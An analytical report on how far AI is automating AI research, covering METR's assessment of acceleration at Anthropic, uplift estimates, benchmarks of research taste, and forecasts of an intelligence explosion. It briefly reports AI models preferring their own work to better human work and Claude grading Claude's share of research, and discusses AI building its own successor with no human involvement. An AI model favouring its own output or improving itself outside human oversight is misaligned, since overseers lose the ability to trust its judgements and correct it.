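AI can nevertheless design excellent original algorithms. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as towns that need electricity. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had been looking for such a method for decades. The researchers said that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely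 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in a statement quoted on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. They checked, simplified and clarified the result.

This model was newer and stronger than any that Chi and colleagues tested, so their results may already be out of date. But the two problems also differ. Everyone knew that a faster spanning-tree method would be valuable, and a proof is enough to show that it works. Nobody can prove that a new training method will improve a large language model, so researchers have to judge whether it is worth trying and then test it.

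### Predicting which ideas will work

One part of this judgement is easy to measure. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested whether AI could predict which of two competing ideas from published papers had performed better. Off-the-shelf models did no better than chance. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and let it look up related papers. This system was right 77% of the time on newer pairs. On a set of language-processing ideas that human experts also judged, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the experts.

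Even 64.4% accuracy could be useful. Suppose a company picks one of eight ideas by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The best idea has to win three comparisons, which it would do about 27% of the time at this accuracy (0.644^3), compared with a 12.5% chance of being picked at random.

The result matters for AGI-hardness because the skill came from specialised training. A general model from 2025 lacked it, but training an ordinary model on a few thousand examples of one kind of judgement was enough for it to outperform human experts. However, the experts did no better than chance, so they were easy to beat. The published ideas had also all seemed promising enough for someone to test and write up, and accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some that AI had suggested.

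In April 2026, Anthropic let a team of AI agents propose and test their own ideas about how a weaker AI, or a person, could supervise a stronger AI. An Anthropic researcher gave each agent a direction to explore, and the agents then worked independently and beat a human-designed method on a fixed score. Clark adds that the experiment was small and that the agents' methods did not yet carry over to a full-scale commercial model. People had also chosen the problem, suggested the directions and decided how to score the results, so the experiment did not show that the agents could find a worthwhile question.

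METR's November tests asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is a large part of what METR's own researchers do. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

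Of the two tasks, the evaluation task is the harder one for both sceptics and optimists to dismiss. Models know a great deal about AI evaluations and can write the code for one, but they failed to think of something that experts would want to measure and that nobody had measured yet. However, METR's staff have demanding standards, and it would help to know how many of their colleagues' first drafts they would also reject.

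### Open-ended research

The AI Scientist, a system developed by the Japanese company Sakana AI and others, attempts whole research projects, from the idea to the finished paper. The first version generated a batch of ideas and then carried out each one without using what it learned from the others. According to *FML-bench*, the second version searches through a tree of experiments and keeps a journal, so that one line of work can benefit from the rest. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference.

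Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept, which seems right. Workshops accept papers much more readily than the conferences that host them, and the team submitted three papers and had one accepted. When Kapoor and colleagues later had agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected all the results.

Publishing a paper is also an odd target, because AI companies want discoveries they can use. Epoch AI therefore tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Its staff marked the results by hand, and on every task all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models are about equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing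 a data centre.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference could be especially damaging in an automated company, where AI systems would have to judge most of one another's work.

Some failures have little to do with originality. GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, in which the model has to find out what went wrong in a research project. Chan and colleagues say that experienced human researchers can complete these tasks in hours or days. The tasks have definite answers, so vague goals don't explain the failures. The tasks also closely resemble the engineering fixes that Clark thinks most AI progress depends on.

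### Taste, reliability or scope

An agent that fails at a research task may be unreliable, meaning that it can do the task but sometimes makes mistakes. It may lack taste, and do good work on an idea that wasn't worth pursuing. Or it may be unable to do the task at all. The difference matters because a company could make up for unreliability by running more copies and checking their work more, but extra copies wouldn't help with a task the agent can't do.

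METR's results for GPT-5 show that unreliability is only part of the explanation, because some tasks were beyond the model's ability. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came only from random slips, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, it would have failed six times in a row on only about one task in 64.

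Agents are also unreliable. When GPT-5.2 post-trained models to use software functions, its average score was 52.5%, with a standard deviation of about 41 points across runs. A company could easily run the agent ten times and keep the best model. It could also discard the 124 attempts on AI4AI-Bench that scored below the original method. Unreliability is a much bigger problem when an expert has to read each result to tell whether it is good.

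Taste is the hardest to assess, because poor choices can have several causes. The agents on AI4AI-Bench made more ambitious changes when they had more time to reason, so some of their caution was due more to limited reasoning than to bad judgement. Wen's experiment suggests that AI can learn to choose between ideas from examples with known results. Neither finding explains the useless evaluations that METR saw or the unoriginal research that Epoch AI saw, where the models had to come up with the options themselves.

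In late 2026, AI systems still fail at hard debugging and at thinking of worthwhile research questions. The debugging failures seem to reflect a limit on the scope of the tasks models can handle. Models will probably improve at this, since they have steadily learned to do longer and more difficult technical tasks. Thinking of a worthwhile question seems to depend more on taste, and progress is harder to extrapolate because researchers have only recently begun to test it.

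### Does research skill rise ahead of general skill?

If AI research does not require general intelligence, AI might become much better at it while staying poor at other things. METR has found that time horizons in other kinds of work also grow exponentially, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

These differences can be expressed as delays. Suppose the horizon in another field is 100 times shorter than in software and machine learning, and both double every 131 days. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so the other field is about 2.4 years behind. It would be 1.2 years behind if its horizon were ten times shorter, and 3.6 years behind if it were a thousand times shorter. In this scenario, AI is further along in the technical side of AI research than in most other work, but it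 improves at the same rate in both, so the lead stays the same. The lead would grow if AI were improving faster only at research.

Other measures also suggest that the abilities rise together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The models have different strengths, but neither is outstanding at one subject and poor at the other. However, the index would not show a growing gap between scored and unscored work.

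AI has also made rapid progress at solving unfamiliar puzzles, a skill closer to the ability to learn new things, which Cotra expected to arrive only after research was automated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and needed a different setup to reach 99.9%. Either score makes it harder to describe the leading research agents as narrow systems that are bad at anything new.

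These results don't prove that AI research requires general ability. Nearly all the agents tested use general-purpose language models, because those are what AI companies sell. If a general model improves at both research and law, that shows broad training helps with both, but not whether a system could have become good at research alone. Similarly, AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini, but that doesn't show that it uses Gemini's training on medieval history.

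The best evidence that AI research could be automated without general intelligence comes from the few cases in which researchers trained a model specifically for research tasks. Wen's team trained GPT-4.1 to judge research ideas, and RSI-Dojo supplies large numbers of practice tasks so that models can learn to do post-training directly instead of relying on a harness. If such training keeps producing large gains in research without comparable gains elsewhere, AI research will seem less likely to require general intelligence. So far it has worked for choosing between ideas that someone else proposed, but nobody has shown that it works for deciding what to study.

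The best evidence on the other side is that models have similar weaknesses inside and outside AI research. They struggled both to design evaluations and to assess philosophical arguments, which have little in common except that no program can mark the answers. One explanation, which the sceptics favour, is that both tasks depend on a general kind of judgement that AI still lacks. Another is that companies have had no good way to train either skill. Training a model only to design better evaluations could help to show which explanation is right. If the model also became better at assessing philosophical arguments, research judgement would look like part of a more general ability, and an AI that is good only at AI research would be harder to build.

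## What measurements inside AI companies show

An AI system that fails a test of research can still make a research team much faster, because people can do the parts it can't. Only measurements inside the companies that build AI can show how much faster. The most thorough so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

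### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

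The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try these models. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Outsiders who track progress by public releases miss the period between that day and the release, when a model may already be helping to build its successor.

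### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team judged that the company was now improving its models about twice as fast at well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. They said they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

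The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

The estimate is also uncertain because the index places easy and hard tasks on a single scale, and the scores alone do not determine how far apart they should be. Placing the hardest tasks further apart makes recent models seem to have improved faster, because only they can do those tasks. METR tried other assumptions about difficulty and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, most of which fitted the data about equally well. The newest models also score close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

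The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more believable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. Newer unreleased models don't fit that pattern well, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

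However, the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is not real. Slow progress before late 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration, since METR uses that period as its baseline.

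### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

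If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI with the same share would have made it about 1.24 times as fast, a useful but modest gain.

Nearly all of this came from AI helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

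### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers several times faster.

Cotra uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. She assumes that AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Suppose each normally doubles twice a year, so effective compute doubles four times. Doubling that pace to eight, with training compute still supplying two, would require six doublings from algorithms, three times the old rate. If algorithms normally supplied four doublings out of six, they would need to supply ten out of twelve, or 2.5 times the old rate. Cotra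 estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, she assumes that researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms:

algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI increases only labour, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Doubling algorithmic progress therefore requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times.

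Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find. A company that makes two years' worth of discoveries in one year uses up two years' worth of the easier ideas but hires only one year's worth of new staff. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift must keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. She therefore thinks the uplift needed today may be about 10, though she says it could be much higher or lower.

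A tenfold uplift is usually a bigger gain than ten times as many researchers, because ten people who have to coordinate rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares the uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring more people, however many it hired.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate of the overall speed-up. The table uses the simplest version of Cotra's assumptions, in which training compute and algorithms previously contributed equally. It leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up.

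| Overall speed-up | Basis | Algorithmic speed-up needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's plausible range | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | Index with all developers included | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | METR's central judgement | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | High end of METR's plausible range | 5 | 25 |

Squaring turns a modest uncertainty about progress into a very large one about researchers. The result also depends on the weight given to labour. Ho and Whitfill gave labour only a third of the weight in their estimates, and by that formula, tripling algorithmic progress would require a 27-fold uplift, which few people would believe. If labour matters that little, algorithmic progress has probably not tripled, or something besides AI helped to speed it up.

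### Why people misjudge their own speed

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls in October, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which is reasonable given its own history.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI made tasks take about 20% longer, while the developers thought it had cut the time by about 20%. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026. But the trial showed that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

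METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but could not get a reliable result. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers gained the most from AI, the trial would underestimate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once. The refusals suggest that AI had become more useful, although the first trial showed that developers can like a tool that slows them down.

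Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but they depend on respondents' own judgement, which the first trial called into question. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One would expect this gap if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR saw tentative reasons to think even these figures were too high.

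Anthropic's staff gave higher numbers. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses AI in its own research, reports estimates that 130 research staff made in March. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold uplift would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having all its employees work four times as fast without AI, including in their meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considered an uplift that large very unlikely. An employee could honestly report writing four times as much code while being far less than four times as productive in this sense.

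### What eight times as much code implies

According to Anthropic's records, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

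Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. In the simplest version,

labour uplift = M^β,

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If that share was half, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI does not help with anything except code.

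Kwa's estimate of the uplift stays at around 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can replace other kinds of research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so they must have become extremely fast at it to produce eight times as much. That would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they would spend more time coding, and a smaller increase in speed would explain the same output.

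It matters more whether a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to about 2. People also write code of little value, such as a program someone at METR made to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

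Research speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments still need chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's threshold is lower than Cotra's because Cotra also accounts for the step from faster research to faster growth in effective compute.

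Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is for the second quarter of 2026, and Cotra's estimate of 10 is for the autumn. The uplift may have grown that quickly, especially if newer models help with much more than code. But the lower estimates are easier to reconcile with each other. If overall progress was 1.4 times as fast, researchers would need to be only about three times as fast, which is close to Kwa's estimate and plausible given the surveys. The main reason to prefer the higher estimates is METR's judgement, which rests largely on evidence that it could not publish.

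### What AI leads and what people still decide

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had taken it over, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

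By August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people only supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely on its own. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, also reports the 26% figure.

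The increase is very fast, but an obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude's role. Claude's share of the work also doesn't show how important that work was, since a company may do thousands of routine tasks for every decision about what its next model should be.

The division of work at OpenAI is similar, where agents work about three days for every day of human work but still need frequent help. Agent days are an even looser measure than lines of code, because they count how long the agents ran rather than how much the company gained from their work.

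Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals. To test one small part of this judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before each moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual decision. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, by April 2026, 64% of the time.

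Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had made a mistake in each, which favoured the models. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model like this could be very useful to someone who is stuck, but a company that let it make every decision would probably do worse.

Systems with such weak judgement have apparently made AI progress much faster, so a large speed-up does not require an AI that can do all of AI research. This is evidence against the view that there would be little acceleration before general intelligence. But it is consistent with the view of more careful sceptics, who said that making programmers ten times as productive might double the pace of research. If METR and Cotra are both right, that is roughly what has happened at Anthropic.

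A true tenfold uplift would be harder for the sceptics to explain, because Cotra defines it to cover all of a researcher's work. By Amdahl's law, it would be possible only if at most a tenth of researchers' former working time went on things that AI cannot speed up or make unnecessary. So either deciding what to study took up no more than a tenth of their time, or AI has begun to help with that too. Even then, the decisions could still require general intelligence, and they might determine most of what the company achieves while taking only an hour a week.

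These measurements are also little evidence of whether a narrow system could have produced the same speed-up, because Anthropic has not compared Claude with a model it trained only for AI research.

Anthropic argues that progress could keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good research taste, because each person would direct far more work. But the company has already run into some limits. Code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and staff now have many more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

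### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next, so a single doubling of progress is not enough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The material that Anthropic removed includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

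The self-reports are a hint that AI's effect on productivity could grow quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a productivity gain of about 15% per index point, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March came to only 9% per point. If the real uplift rose from fourfold in March to tenfold in October, the gain over that period exceeded 15% per point, provided that the company's best models improved by fewer than about six and a half points. However, the fourfold figure comes from a survey and the tenfold figure from a rough calculation, so they are weak evidence that the threshold has been passed, and a reason to measure the uplift properly.

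The assessment also does not show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause, but compute kept growing, at about threefold a year by Kwa's estimate. If that growth stopped, faster researchers might not have enough compute for their experiments, and nobody has yet observed how much progress would slow.

It is also unclear whether the gains extend to general ability. The index measures performance on tasks with clear answers. Reed and Ruthenis both doubt that automated AI research would soon lead to general superintelligence, but they expect scores on such tasks to rise quickly, so a doubling in the rate of improvement isn't evidence against their view. Their view would be weaker if Anthropic's models were also improving twice as fast at work that is hard to score, but METR considers the link between the index and wider real-world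 ability uncertain.

Another approach is to count discoveries, which reflect the aims of research more directly than benchmark scores or lines of code. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. METR's *Notes* describe it briefly. Public records leave out the training methods that AI companies keep secret. Results in all three fields are also fairly easy to check, so even a clear acceleration there would not show whether other kinds of work had sped up.

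### What outsiders can check

METR's conclusions deserve more weight than the public data alone would justify, because METR saw much more than it could publish. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would let readers directly check the first step in Cotra's argument. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said competitors could learn from the details how to go faster. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

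METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own reporting on these risks. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

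By August, that kind of acceleration was the main issue. Anthropic's early warning threshold for it is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. But Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

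In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. The threshold is based on the *fastest* sustained rate in the past, while METR compared recent progress with an earlier period that may have been unusually slow. If it was, progress could be twice as fast by METR's measure and still fall short of the threshold.

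METR also disclosed problems with its own independence. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the collaboration, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

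## What researchers and forecasters expect

Nobody has yet measured whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon become good at everything else, so forecasts on that point depend on judgement. The best-informed people often have a stake in the answer, since some work for companies that would profit from automated research and others campaign to slow it down. The forecasts also come from small samples.

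### Interviews with researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

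This near-agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who find the subject silly were probably less likely to agree to an hour's interview. Ten of the 25 participants were found through recommendations and through contacts from an AI safety training programme. The interviewers also asked about AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. AI already does that, so a participant could expect such systems without expecting AI to replace researchers.

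Participants disagreed more about the route to automated research. Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path of steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that only new ideas could remove. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, because AI could search through a vast number of possible choices about how to train a model. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce the ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise those ideas in advance.

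The two groups explained their disagreement in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Participants at the companies also said that believers tend to leave universities for companies. If so, some of the agreement inside each group comes from who chose to work there, and the number of people on each side is weak evidence about which side is right.

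Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to reject the bad ones. A researcher at a leading company expected that AI that was excellent at coding would need little further progress to be excellent at AI research. A start-up founder thought that a model with very uneven abilities would get stuck on whatever it did badly, so an explosion would become more likely as those abilities evened out. This is close to the view that AI research needs general intelligence, though the founder was describing what would sustain the feedback loop of AI improving AI rather than what would start it.

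These counts are approximate. Field alone grouped the answers into themes, and the team used Claude to sort participants into categories.

An older set of interviews shows how quickly such views can become outdated. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their expectations for the next five years. Two predicted AI agents that could run experiments from a written description, which might automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. All eight expected AI to take over coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

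They were right about which work would come first, but METR's May 2026 survey suggests the pessimists underestimated the size of the effect.

Owen also cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which more than half of AI researchers gave at least even odds that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044. Individual answers ranged from years to centuries and varied with the wording of the question. Respondents agreed more that AI research would be among the harder occupations to automate fully, which would make it one of the last to be automated. But they answered before coding agents became widely useful, and they may have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate.

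### Why the same evidence does not settle the dispute

The workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half in July 2025. Those with strong opinions mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that participants easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

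- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research and raises productivity by 20%, then tenfold, then a hundredfold. The faster pace soon removes whatever obstacles remain.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are too small to keep the improvements compounding.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI never learns to do some of the work, and that work sets the pace.
- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress requires something new that AI cannot do yet.

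On the last view, people would still be essential even if AI automated every task on today's list. Anthropic's bottleneck in code review is a small example. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would answer that AI can learn to review code too.

Skeptics of an intelligence explosion and people who expect one can both fit most evidence to their views. In 2025, AI systems were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Skeptics could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while others could blame clumsy software that someone would soon fix. Similarly, when AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect an explosion see help with automating the rest. Skeptics suspect that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only reaching the hard ones sooner. Kapoor, who took part in the workshop, later made much the same distinction between checkable and open-ended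 work. Toner and colleagues concluded that an explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

The participants still wanted better measurements. They said some of the most valuable would measure how well AI handles long tasks and "messy" tasks with vague goals, and whether it can learn new facts and skills as it works. They also wanted to know how fast research was advancing inside companies, and the size and sophistication of the tasks staff there gave to AI.

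Toner and colleagues proposed a ladder of tests that starts with engineering and moves up through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to setting a research strategy. At the time, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Full automation requires the top rung, so clear evidence about full automation might appear only shortly before AI achieved it. They suggested timing how long AI takes to climb the lower rungs instead, which helps only if the upper rungs take about as long.

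Workshop participants also disagreed about whether skill at AI research would carry over to other work. Some thought it obviously would, while others, like Reed, expected companies to need costly data from each new field. Toner and colleagues suggested checking whether AI needs less data to learn new tasks as AI research becomes more automated. Few forecasts since then have used this kind of measurement.

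### The odds of a large speed-up

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had earned that title through their accuracy in forecasting competitions. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This threefold acceleration would have to begin by the start of 2027. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

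Both groups then made forecasts assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median probability of the acceleration rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. METR concluded that such evidence would resolve most of the disagreement, but both groups still thought the acceleration unlikely. The experts put its probability above 50% only if a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then.

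The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of several extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups were asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration implied general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split. The superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

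The study had 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. The study is more useful for showing where the participants disagreed than for its percentages.

Clark gives a much higher figure for a different event. In May 2026, he estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought someone might demonstrate it with a smaller model within a year or two. Doing it with the leading models would be harder, since they cost far more and depend on many very skilled people.

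Clark's figure is compatible with the experts' 20%, because AI could do all the research by itself and still speed up progress less than threefold, for instance because experiments need chips. His figure also doesn't cover whether the successor would be good at anything besides AI research. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the field from the inside and has a stake in how people see it, though he says he reached this view reluctantly and from public information. He doubts AI's creativity, so his 60% depends on either models becoming more creative as they grow or uncreative research being enough.

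### From the best AI researcher to the best at everything

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts research skill and general skill separately. Its first milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

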